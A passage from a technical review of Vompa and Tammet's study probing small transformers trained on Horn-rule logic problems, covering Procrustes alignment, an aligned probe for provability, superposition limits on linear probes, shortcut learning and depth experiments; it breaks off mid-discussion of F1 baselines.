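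Some applications, such as aligning molecules, forbid reflections because a molecule's mirror image can be a different substance. *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, by Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, treats this version of the problem, in which $R$ must be a pure rotation. If $UV^\top$ is a reflection, the solution is to reverse the sign of the direction with the smallest singular value, which raises the squared distance by four times that value. Reading hidden states doesn't require this restriction, since reflections preserve dot products just as rotations do, and Vompa and Tammet allow reflections.

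### Whether layers differ mainly by a rotation

Procrustes alignment always finds a best-fitting rotation, even between two barely related layers, so whether the rotation captures most of the change between layers has to be tested empirically. Vompa and Tammet describe a layer as a nonlinear change that sorts information into separable parts, accompanied by a rotation of the whole space. They cite a finding that consecutive transformer layers have near-perfect Procrustes similarity.

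The finding comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, who examined language models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They centred the states of two consecutive layers, scaled each set to total size 1, and computed

$$1 - \min_{A} \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|_F^2$$

The models scored about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The score uses the best-fitting linear map $A$, which need not be orthogonal, so it measures linearity and is only weak evidence of rotation. Suppose a layer tripled one coordinate of its states and divided another by three. If the states were spread equally in the two directions, the score would be 1, but the best rotation, even with an overall scale factor, would leave 39% of the targets' squared size unexplained.

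The high score is also largely due to each layer adding its update to the existing state. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates are small, so neighbouring layers are nearly the same. When they scored the updates alone, linearity fell significantly. This is because the best linear predictions of the new state and of the update have the same error, but the update is much smaller, so the error is a larger share of it. If an update is a tenth as long as the state, its squared size is 1% of the state's. The full state could then score 0.99 even if the update scored zero, and predicting no change would already score about 0.99.

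Further training on particular tasks made the updates more linear. For OPT-1.3B, the score without the residual stream rose by 0.382 after training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores cannot exceed 1, so it was at most about 0.62 before that training. Averages can also hide exceptions, and in some layers of the same model a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest. A deduction that changes the status of one or two propositions could well produce this pattern.

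Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied the same score to two models that take images and text, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. They report almost perfectly linear behaviour for both kinds of token, with a slight decline over the layers for LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens. The text result is weak evidence because they had only 1,563 text tokens, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. With fewer tokens than dimensions, a linear map can fit practically any targets exactly. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test. Their second score, meant to leave out the residual stream, adds no information. As printed, its formula is equivalent to the first, since adding the identity matrix to the fitted map turns one into the other.

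Chang and Bergen (2025) isolate rotation more directly in *Bigram Subnetworks*. They used 128,000 tokens to fit linear maps from each layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models to the model's input and to its final layer, then examined how much each map rotates. The first layer produced a sharp rotation, away from vectors that represent the current token and towards vectors that represent the next one. So large rotations do occur in trained transformers, at least in the first layer.

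Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, found that rotation is usually the smaller part of the predictable movement between layers. Quemy tracked average hidden states through the layers of two Pythia models, with one average for each possible next token, and reduced them to 16 dimensions. Rotation made up between 4% and 45% of the predictable movement, depending on the layer. The rest was movement along a gradient, which can stretch or squeeze the set of states but cannot circulate. This split is reasonably accurate for small rotations but understates large ones. For a quarter turn, only half of the straight-line step from start to finish counts as rotation.

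The movement is also not entirely linear. At full width, the share of a step that no affine map could capture was 3.4% for the average states but a median of 17% for individual states, which are what an aligned probe reads. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) found even larger variation within a single model. In GPT-2, the best linear map explained 99.6% of the output of one feedforward block but only 22% of another's.

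Attention also limits how well a rotation can align two layers, because $R$ acts on each token separately while attention brings in information from other tokens. If attention copies the fact that C is true from another token to the C in "A and C to D", no rotation of that C's earlier state can supply this information. It should end up in the residual of the fit instead, which is useful for studying deduction. But the fit between layers should then be worse where the network does most of its reasoning.

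Most of this evidence concerns neighbouring layers, whereas Vompa and Tammet align each layer directly with the target, which may be seven layers away. Small departures can add up over that distance. *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced blocks of Mistral 7B with linear maps. Replacing one block near the end did little harm, but when the replacements covered five blocks in a row, the quality of the linear fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60.

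A direct test would fit an orthogonal map and an unrestricted linear map on the same tokens and compare their errors on new ones. If the orthogonal map did nearly as well, that would support Vompa and Tammet's account. Their own evidence is less direct and comes from how their networks encode each token's role.

### Similarity to the type embeddings

In ordinary text, a model has to infer which words state facts and which belong to rules. Vompa and Tammet supply this information by adding one or more type embeddings to each token's input vector. These learned vectors mark the token's role as a fact, query, rule, premise, conclusion, or the marker before the query. For instance, the A in the rule "A to B" enters the network as the sum of three vectors, one for the proposition A, one for "rule" and one for "premise".

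They then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at each layer and each type embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Even at the input, it would not normally be 1, because the type embedding is only part of the sum. If the three vectors for A were perpendicular to each other and equally long, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with their sum.

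Vompa and Tammet used Procrustes alignment to rotate each layer's hidden states back towards the input. This recovered much of the similarity that the raw states lose from layer to layer. The aligned states also showed a clear margin between tokens with a given role and those without it. The results are averages over three training runs of the eight-layer network.

This is good evidence that the network preserves role information throughout, in a form that a rotation can bring back to its original direction, but weaker evidence that the layers mainly rotate. Many tokens share each type embedding, so the embeddings probably account for much of the variation in the input, and restoring them is one of the best ways to reduce the fit's error. A layer that also stretched or bent its states could give a similar result if it kept tokens with different roles well apart.

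Roles are also an easier case than provability. A premise remains a premise in every layer, but a proposition's status can change as the network derives it. When D still has to be deduced, no input vector marks it as provable, so aligning later states with the input gives nothing to compare them with. The output weights do define a direction for "provable", so the comparison can be made at the last layer.

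## The aligned probe step by step

Vompa and Tammet look for provability with an aligned probe, which rotates an earlier layer's hidden states into the space of the last layer and then processes them as the network processes its final states. The probe gives a probability of "provable" for any token after any layer.

### The procedure

The network is already trained, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

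1. Run the network on a sample of the training problems, the calibration set, and save the tokens' hidden states after every layer.
2. For each layer $\ell$, stack the saved states into $H^{(\ell)}$ and the final states of the same tokens into $H^*$. Decompose $H^{(\ell)\top}H^*$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$ and set $R^{(\ell)} = UV^\top$.
3. Run the network on validation problems and rotate each hidden state $h$ to $hR^{(\ell)}$.
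4. Apply the network's final normalisation to the result.
5. Take the dot products with the output weights $w_p$ for "provable" and $w_u$ for "unprovable", and turn the two scores into probabilities with softmax.
6. Repeat this for every token and layer, and compare the predictions with the answers of a logic solver.

The normalisation in step 4 is RMSNorm, which scales a vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

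$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}{d}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The rotation has to come first because the gains belong to the final layer's coordinates. In Vompa and Tammet's networks, training pushes some gains close to zero and makes others negative, so applying them in the wrong coordinates would change the reading.

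Vompa and Tammet do not give the size of the calibration set, but it does not need to be large. Their random training problems average about 35 rules before balancing, with about two premises per rule, so a hundred problems contain more than ten thousand tokens.

At the last layer, $H^{(\ell)}$ and $H^*$ are the same matrix and $R$ is normally the identity. The procedure then reproduces the network's own output calculation, so at the token that produces the answer it gives the actual answer. Vompa and Tammet call the result everywhere else a hypothetical confidence score. Training applied the loss only to the network's outputs, so it did not directly teach the network to mark the C in "B to C" in a form that the output weights could read. A correct reading of C is therefore more interesting, and a failure less surprising, than if training had taught this directly.

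The softmax in step 5 also forces a choice between "provable" and "unprovable". The vocabulary has 256 entries, including the names of the propositions, which the network needs when it writes out its reasoning. A hidden state might point mainly towards one of those names and only incidentally favour "provable" over "unprovable", but the aligned probe would still return "provable".

### The equivalent linear probe

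The procedure amounts to a linear probe with a different direction at each layer. The predicted class depends on the difference between the two scores,

$$\frac{g \odot (hR)}{\mathrm{rms}(hR)} \cdot (w_p - w_u) = \frac{h \cdot R\,(g \odot (w_p - w_u))}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

Two facts give the right-hand side. A rotation or reflection keeps the length of a vector, so $\mathrm{rms}(hR)$ equals $\mathrm{rms}(h)$. And both the gains and $R$ can move from one side of a dot product to the other. Since the denominator is positive, the prediction is "provable" exactly when $h \cdot q^{(\ell)}$ is positive, where

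$$q^{(\ell)} = R^{(\ell)}\,(g \odot (w_p - w_u))$$

The vector in brackets is the same for every layer. Alignment only turns it, so $q^{(\ell)}$ has the same length throughout the network.

Substituting $\mathrm{rms}(h) = \|h\|/\sqrt{d}$ turns the difference in scores into $\sqrt{d}\,\|q^{(\ell)}\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $q^{(\ell)}$. The probability therefore depends only on this angle, which makes confidence comparable across layers even if hidden states grow longer with depth. The boundary between the classes also always passes through the origin, so the probe cannot adjust a threshold to correct for a shift that a layer adds to every state.

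### Comparison with a labelled probe

The obvious alternative is to train a new probe at each layer on the solver's labels, with no restriction on its direction or threshold. Given enough data, this probe should do at least about as well as the aligned probe, since $q^{(\ell)}$ is one of the directions it can learn.

A labelled probe can do much better than the aligned probe if a layer stores the right information but the angles between features differ from those in the final layer. Suppose "C is provable" adds (1, 0) to the state in both layers, while another feature X adds (0, 1) in the final layer and (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier one. In the final layer, the direction (1, 0) scores 1 for C and 0 for X. In the earlier layer, the angle between the two features is 53 degrees instead of 90, and no rotation can change it. If the alignment leaves C's direction in place, the aligned probe scores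 0.6 when only X is present and wrongly predicts "provable". A labelled probe can learn the direction (1, −0.75), which scores 1 for C and 0 for X in the earlier layer.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. Here (1, 0) represents C in both layers, but the vector that reads C cleanly differs between them. To read C cleanly, the probe vector must be at right angles to the vectors that represent other features, though the vectors that represent features may overlap with one another.

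The labelled probe's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can rely on a different cue at each layer. The aligned probe can't be fitted to the most predictive direction at each layer. Running both on the same hidden states takes little compute and is more informative than running either alone.

| Labelled probe | Aligned probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Provability, or a cue for it, lies where the output weights would read it after rotation |
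| Accurate | Inaccurate | Provability, or a cue for it, lies in another direction, or the rotation fits badly |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | No linear probe can read provability at this layer |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The labelled probe had too little data or overfitted |

For a fair comparison, the researcher should rescale the states to the same size for both probes and split the data by problem. Tokens from one problem share the same facts and rules, so putting some in the training set and others in the test set would leak information. Reporting the cosine similarity between the two directions would also help. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of around 0.06, so even 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A low value is harder to interpret, because two quite different directions can both predict the same feature well.

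### How alignment can backdate a conclusion

Vompa and Tammet describe their probe as "training-free", and it uses no gradient descent or labels. But fitting $R$ still sets tens of thousands of free parameters, and the targets are final hidden states, which may already contain the answer. An early layer could therefore appear to hold a conclusion that the network derived later.

The two-dimensional example shows how if we change the third token. The first two tokens still move from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), but the third now has the state (3, 0) after layer $\ell$ and the target (0, −3). If the direction (0, −1) means provable in the final layer, the first token is unprovable and the third is provable. The states of these two tokens point the same way after layer $\ell$, so the network must have separated them afterwards.

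The product of the two matrices is now

$$H^\top H^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -5 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third token outweighs the first in the fit because its vector is longer. This $R$, a reflection, takes the third token to (0, −3), exactly on its target, and the aligned probe classifies it as provable one layer too early. The first token goes to (0, −2), opposite its target, so the probe wrongly classifies it as provable too. With equal gains and a score difference measured along (0, −1), both tokens get a probability of 80%, because the probability depends only on direction. With the quarter turn from the original example, the probe would have classified both as unprovable after layer $\ell$, which is correct when the conclusion has not yet been reached.

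This example is constructed, not taken from a trained network. With thousands of tokens, many would have to change together to change the fit much, which might happen if a layer derived a large share of the conclusions at once.

A subtler problem is that the solution $UV^\top$ discards the singular values, which measure how strongly directions in the two layers match. It rotates a direction that barely correlates with its counterpart as fully as one that matches perfectly. Suppose part of an early hidden state records whether many rules conclude a proposition, and this agrees with the proposition's final status for 60% of tokens. If neither this direction nor the one for "provable" correlates with any other direction in the opposite layer, $R$ will rotate the first fully onto the second. The probe would then be right 60% of the time before the network had deduced anything.

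The aligned probe, like the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, is fitted to the network itself instead of to true labels. This offers some protection against attributing to the network things it never learned, but neither method distinguishes what a layer already holds from what later layers add.

Testing on new problems, as Vompa and Tammet do, guards against a rotation that merely fits noise, but not against backdating. If the same kinds of token change status in the same way in every problem, a rotation that backdates them in the calibration set will also backdate them in the validation set.

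A more direct check is to fit $R$ only on tokens whose status does not change, such as those that state the given facts and mentions of propositions that never become provable. In the example, leaving out the third token makes the fit return the quarter turn, and the probe then correctly classifies that token as not yet provable. Choosing these tokens requires the solver's labels, so the method is no longer label-free. It also requires care, because a mention of fact A inside a rule carries A's status only after attention has brought it there. Facts also have their own type embedding, so a rotation fitted this way might align "fact" with "provable" and miss conclusions whose provability the network encodes differently.

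Looking at provable and unprovable tokens separately also helps, because backdating in the example also meant misreading the first token. Vompa and Tammet score their probe by F1, which combines the share of "provable" predictions that are right with the share of provable tokens found. If half the tokens were provable, a probe that called every token provable would score 0.67.

A state at C that favours "provable" might reflect the status of the query, D, rather than that of C. Attention runs in both directions within the problem statement, so information about the query can reach every rule, and the output weights encode the answer to the query. Comparing the readings at C in problems where C and D have opposite statuses would show which status the probe detects.

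### Three assumptions about the hidden states

Vompa and Tammet state the assumptions behind the method: logical properties are linearly decodable, deduction is non-linear, and settled conclusions stay settled.

Forward chaining only adds to the known facts, so its conclusions stay settled. A network, however, could overwrite C's status after using C to derive D, and nothing in the loss would directly penalise this. After the last layer, the state at C cannot affect the answer, because no later layer reads it. If the network did discard C, the final states would contain nothing about C for the earlier ones to align with, and the probe might miss C even in the layers where it was present. A labelled probe could test for this by checking whether propositions that become decodable early remain decodable through the last layer.

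The stability also holds only for "provable". Until the network derives D, D's state may look the same as that of a proposition that will never be provable. The assumption therefore fails for the tokens that matter most for finding deductions.

The claim that deduction is non-linear is easy to prove for rules with several premises. Any linear function of two truth values plus a constant satisfies

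$$f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$$

For "and", the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. A rule with a single premise only has to copy A's status to B, and copying can be linear. But the status usually has to come from another token, so no rotation can supply it. The assumption is therefore sound as a description of deduction, but it doesn't show that alignment separates deduction from everything else. The reflection in the example absorbed a change of status, and a layer that only stretched its states would leave a residual without deducing anything.

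Linear decodability is the most important assumption. The eight-layer network whose decisions Vompa and Tammet traced had no feedforward steps, so they could not have decoded premises non-linearly, but attention could still do so. When a token attends to itself, its attention score multiplies coordinates of its own state together. The score could therefore detect whether two coordinates have the same sign, which a linear probe cannot.

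### Represented but not linearly accessible

A network can also store every feature linearly and still defeat a linear probe. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often run together. Features are linearly represented if the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

$$h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m$$

They are linearly accessible if each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $h$ comes close to $z_i$. That product is

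$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The sum at the end is interference from other features. When there are more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, this interference cannot be zero for every feature.

In the simplest case, which has one dimension, B's provability adds 1 to a number and C's provability adds 2. The number is 0 if neither is provable, 1 for B alone, 2 for C alone and 3 for both. Both features are linearly represented, and the number determines both exactly. Yet no threshold separates 1 and 3, where B is provable, from 0 and 2. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear probe for B is right 75% of the time.

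The same probe can look perfect on a limited set of problems. If C is never provable without B, the value 2 never occurs, and a threshold of 0.5 always gives the right answer for B. The probe then gets B wrong on the first problem where only C is provable. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show this effect in controlled experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. A linear probe that was perfect on familiar combinations of features failed on combinations that appeared only at test time. The information was still there, because a non-linear method that was given the feature vectors recovered the features almost perfectly.

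In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two rarely active features add 1 and −1 to the same number. If each is active 5% of the time, a simple non-linear decoder explains about 95% of a feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50% however rare the features are. They conclude that a low probe score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is absent. This example is less of a problem for yes-or-no questions, since a threshold of 0.5 would correctly identify whether the first feature is active unless both are.

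The number of dimensions needed for linear access depends mainly on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if $k$ of $m$ features can be active, a linear readout that works for every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. With non-linear decoding, a width that grows in proportion to $k$ is enough. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculated that, ignoring constant factors, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 lies in between. The limit on linear readouts also holds when the probe only has to classify yes-or-no features.

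These are worst-case results, though, and a probe's average accuracy on ordinary inputs can be much better. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that for a typical input a width proportional to $k$ is enough even for linear readouts. Without noise, the width

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

keeps every error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 150 propositions, the size of the logic vocabulary, three of them active, errors below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives 247 dimensions. The main logic networks have 256. With ten active features the formula asks for 825, although it is conservative and a smaller width may do. It also assumes that the feature vectors point in random directions, and Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

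The logic networks are less crowded than these figures suggest, since 256 dimensions have room for 150 perpendicular directions. But the same hidden states must also encode each token's identity and role, and perhaps rules that the network has combined. Vompa and Tammet expect the number of active features to depend on the algorithm. Forward chaining needs only one rule's premises at a time, at most three, whereas rule synthesis may have to keep track of many more. If they are right, a linear probe can detect forward chaining more easily than its main rival, rule synthesis, and finding only forward chaining may partly be a result of the method.

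A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a network never derived a conclusion. The trace may also just appear in a later layer. Vompa and Tammet suggest that deep networks can overcome interference by using extra layers, for example to refine their estimates of the features step by step or to combine copies held at several tokens. The hidden states could then contain C's status several layers before the aligned probe can read it. So C may first become decodable after the layer where the network derived it, or before that layer if the alignment makes it decodable too early.

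## The Horn-rule experiment and its traces

It makes sense to look for traces of forward chaining only in a network that solves logic problems by deduction, and training on logic problems does not reliably produce such a network. Zhang and colleagues documented this difficulty, and four years later Vompa and Tammet designed their experiment around it.

### Shortcuts in logic problems

Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. Rule-priority (RP) draws the facts and rules at random, while label-priority (LP) fixes the truth values first. The BERT they trained on RP failed mainly on the deeper LP problems, but the one trained on LP failed even on shallow RP problems, with 66.9% accuracy at depth 1 and 53.0% at depth 2.

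Training on both kinds of problems did not make BERT generalize reliably. It scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on LP*, a variant of LP with more alternative proofs.

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue, such as the number of rules, instead of deducing. This cue comes from the logic itself, because adding a rule can never make a provable proposition unprovable. The query was provable in 49.9% of RP problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. The RP-trained BERT's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on RP problems balanced for the number of rules.

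Balancing the data against one cue is feasible, but cues can predict the answer more accurately in combination. Of the RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had a provable query. The share rose to 97.5% among those whose facts and rules also contained between 2.65 and 2.75 propositions on average, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. Discarding provable problems from that last group until both answers are equally common would leave 1.8% of it. A researcher would have to generate about 56 times as many problems to compensate.

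Other work on reasoning without written steps has found similar failures. Lin (2025) reports in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* that models trained on problems without a fixed pattern tend to overfit one pattern and fail to generalise beyond it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) report somewhat more encouraging results in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. The transformers they trained from scratch first memorised their examples, then solved new problems of the same kind, and eventually generalised across distributions. A network that scores well on familiar kinds of problems may have reached only the second stage, so it also needs testing on other kinds.

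### The problems and the network

Vompa and Tammet trained their networks only on RP problems and used LP as the main test. Their RP generator picks between 5 and 30 propositions, up to four times as many rules, and a random set of facts. The resulting rules have no overall direction. The LP generator arranges the propositions in levels and gives each a truth value. It then links each level to the next with rules that respect those values, and adds random distractor rules that do not make any false proposition provable. The facts are the true propositions in the first level.

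The two kinds of problem follow the same logic but offer different shortcuts, as the correlations with a provable query show (before any balancing by r2, described below):

| Feature of the problem | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.171 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.090 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | 0.437 |

A network that learned to count the rules concluding the query when trained on RP would gain little from doing so on LP, and one that learned to count facts would be misled. But the total number of rules correlates with the answer in the same direction in both. A good score on LP is therefore strong evidence against most of these shortcuts, but weaker evidence against counting all the rules.

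The training problems had logical depths from 0 to 6. In random data, the number of problems falls exponentially with depth, so Vompa and Tammet kept generating until they had 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and answer, or 700,000 in all. They tested the networks within this range and beyond it, with up to 60 propositions and depths up to 12.

The basic network follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 layers, hidden states of 256 numbers and four parallel attention heads. Without feedforward steps it has about 2.2 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. Adding feedforward steps made no systematic difference to accuracy, so the main results come from networks without them.

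### Three changes to training

The first change is a form of data augmentation that Vompa and Tammet call r2. It gives each training problem a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make an unprovable query provable, r2 adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a provable query unprovable, it removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left, using removals that keep the remaining problem deep. It usually replaces what it removes with something similar that does not restore the proof.

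Near-copies make shortcuts expensive for a linear classifier. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the lists of surface features, such as the number of rules, for the two problems in a pair. If the classifier has weights $w$ and its scores for the two problems are to differ by at least $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|w\| \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\phi_1 - \phi_2\|}$$

The more alike the problems are, the larger a linear classifier's weights must be, and training penalises large weights. But Vompa and Tammet point out that a transformer, which is not a linear classifier, could learn to distinguish original problems from altered ones and apply a different shortcut to each.

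Across the combined data, r2 cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation for the number of rules that conclude the query fell from 0.486 to 0.131, the largest remaining among the ten measured features.

The second change lets attention run in both directions within the problem statement. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the rule "B to C" came after "A and C to D", the C in "A and C to D" could not receive the information that C is provable. Two-way attention removes this dependence on the order of the rules. It also matters for the probe, because under one-way attention many tokens could not hold the status of their own proposition, however well the network reasoned.

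The third change, the corrective objective, trains the network to answer each problem both directly and with a written chain of thought. The two answers follow the problem in a single sequence, and a mask stops each from attending to the other. Both answers can attend to the problem statement, but its tokens cannot attend to either answer, so the problem's hidden states have to serve both tasks.

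The written answers are forward-chaining proofs. At each step, a solver scans the rules from left to right and writes down the first new conclusion it can derive, stopping when it reaches the query or runs out of conclusions. The networks Vompa and Tammet probed had therefore been trained to write out forward chaining, and the question is whether they also carry it out in their hidden states. Finding traces of it there would not show that a network would discover the algorithm from final answers alone.

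Vompa and Tammet trained 8-layer networks with every combination of the three changes. These are the accuracies in direct mode within the training range, for networks without feedforward steps:

| Changes to training | RP (%) | LP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| r2 | 55.7 | 58.2 |
| Two-way attention | 89.2 | 56.8 |
| Joint training | 92.6 | 66.3 |
| r2 and two-way attention | 83.3 | 65.6 |
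| r2 and joint training | 93.0 | 77.7 |
| Two-way attention and joint training | 98.4 | 81.0 |
| All three | 98.4 | 85.7 |

The result in the first row matches what Zhang and colleagues found on a different network. With r2 alone, accuracy on RP falls to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network relying on shortcuts has nothing to learn from once the shortcuts are gone.

Joint training helps most. Across eight pairs of networks that differ only in whether they had joint training, including those with feedforward steps, it raised direct accuracy on LP by 7.3 to 34.3 points, with an average of 18.9. The two answers do not have to be in one sequence, since training on them as separate examples gave 85.3%, compared with 85.7% for a single sequence.

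Vompa and Tammet tested whether r2 helped only because it doubled the number of training problems. They applied r2 to half the original data, which kept the total the same, and average accuracy on LP over three training runs still rose from 76.9% to 85.1%. The gain varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, but the average was the same as with the full amount of data.

### The effect of depth

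Even with all three changes, the 8-layer network got about one LP problem in seven wrong in direct mode. Adding layers almost eliminated these errors:

| Layers | Direct, depths 0–6 (%) | Chain of thought, depths 0–6 (%) | Direct, depths 7–12 (%) | Chain of thought, depths 7–12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 24 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
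| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

These results are for LP problems with up to 30 propositions. Within the training range, the average accuracy of direct mode is within one percentage point of chain of thought from 24 layers on. Vompa and Tammet use a stricter test, which requires direct mode to be within one point at every depth from 0 to 6, both in that network and in all larger ones. On LP, direct mode first passes this test at 48 layers.

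At depths 7 to 12 the gap narrows but remains, with the 128-layer network reaching 93.2% in direct mode against 98.3% with chain of thought. Direct-mode accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of layers, as the 96-layer network does worse than the 64-layer one. Vompa and Tammet give a single result for each size, but they also trained three versions of the 8-layer network, and accuracy at these depths had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across them. The 93.2% could therefore change noticeably if they retrained the largest network.

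On problems with up to 60 propositions, twice the training limit, the 128-layer network scored 98.9% at depths 0 to 6 and 78.0% at depths 7 to 12 when answering directly. Chain of thought scored 97.0% and 83.0%. The comparison makes direct mode look somewhat better than it is, because chain of thought also makes more mistakes on these larger problems.

The improvement doesn't come just from more parameters. An 8-layer network with 16 attention heads is about as large as the 128-layer network with four heads, but it reached only 90.6% on LP within the training range. The original network reached 87.2% when trained for four times as long. Extra layers also don't help without joint training. With only r2 and two-way attention, accuracy on LP was 65.6% at 8 layers, 53.9% at 16 and 61.6% at 32.

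This pattern fits an algorithm made of successive steps, but the amount of depth is puzzling. Forward chaining needs about one layer per round, so six rounds should fit into eight layers. Yao, Du and colleagues studied chains of two to four steps in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* and found that the number of layers needed grows only linearly with the number of steps, although the training data needed grows exponentially. Vompa and Tammet kept the amount of data fixed, and their networks may have used additional layers to compensate for carrying out each step imprecisely. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that spare layers let a network repeat deductions for accuracy or retrieve the facts it needs a few at a time.

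When Vompa and Tammet replaced eight different layers with a single layer looped eight times, keeping feedforward steps in both networks, average direct accuracy on LP rose from 89.1% to 95.9%. This is consistent with forward chaining, which also applies the same operation in every round. But accuracy alone cannot show which algorithm a network has learned, so they examined the hidden states.

### Provability across the problem statement

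A network that carries out forward chaining has to keep track of the conclusions it has reached. Vompa and Tammet reasoned that it might store each proposition's status at the tokens that mention it in the problem statement. They therefore applied the aligned probe to every token of LP problems at depths 0 to 6. The probe rotates each layer's activations and then applies the network's own output weights. A logic solver supplied the correct answers.

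The probe's F1 score rose with the number of layers in the network. Vompa and Tammet conclude that the provability of intermediate steps becomes "increasingly apparent across the entire problem statement" in deeper networks, and call the result a trace of forward chaining.

This is more impressive than an ordinary probe result because the loss never directly rewarded the networks for marking these tokens. They had also trained on RP problems, so a shortcut specific to RP would help only to a limited extent on LP. Direct accuracy improves along with the rise, as expected if deeper networks answer better because they derive more of the intermediate conclusions.

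Still, it is a correlation between two things that both grow with depth. In the first version of the paper, Vompa and Tammet wrote that they still found the exact mechanisms elusive after probing hundreds of saved networks. They also describe no baseline for what the F1 score would have been without any deduction, so it is unclear how much the rise in F1 adds to the evidence.

### What the F1 score needs to be compared with

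F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "provable" labels that are right) and recall (the share of provable tokens found), and it stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the provable tokens that the probe labels correctly, $FP$ the unprovable tokens it labels "provable", and $FN$ the provable tokens it misses. The formula leaves out unprovable tokens that the probe labels correctly.

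The small problem from the beginning shows that a high score can be misleading. It has the fact A, the rules "A to B", "B to C", "A and C to D" and "E to F", and the query D. Not counting the marker before the query, the problem has eleven tokens, nine of which stand for a provable proposition.

| Tokens labelled "provable" | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the given fact, A | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
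| A and B (one round of deduction) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.71 |
| A, B and C (two rounds) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| A, B, C and D (three rounds) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All tokens | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Every proposition that is a fact or the conclusion of a rule | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Two methods that chain no rules score higher than two rounds of correct deduction. The first labels everything "provable". The second excludes only E, which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, and scores higher than the first.

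On a larger set of problems, labelling every token "provable" gives a baseline F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of provable tokens. The LP generator assigns truth values at random, so about half the propositions are provable. If half of their mentions were also provable, the baseline would be the 0.67 calculated earlier. The baseline depends only on the test problems, so it is the same for every network and cannot by itself explain why F1 rises with depth.

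A change in how often the probe says "provable" could explain it, however. Suppose the probe labels a random share $q$ of the tokens "provable". Its precision is then $\pi$ and its recall is $q$, so its expected F1 is roughly

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2\pi q}{\pi + q}$$

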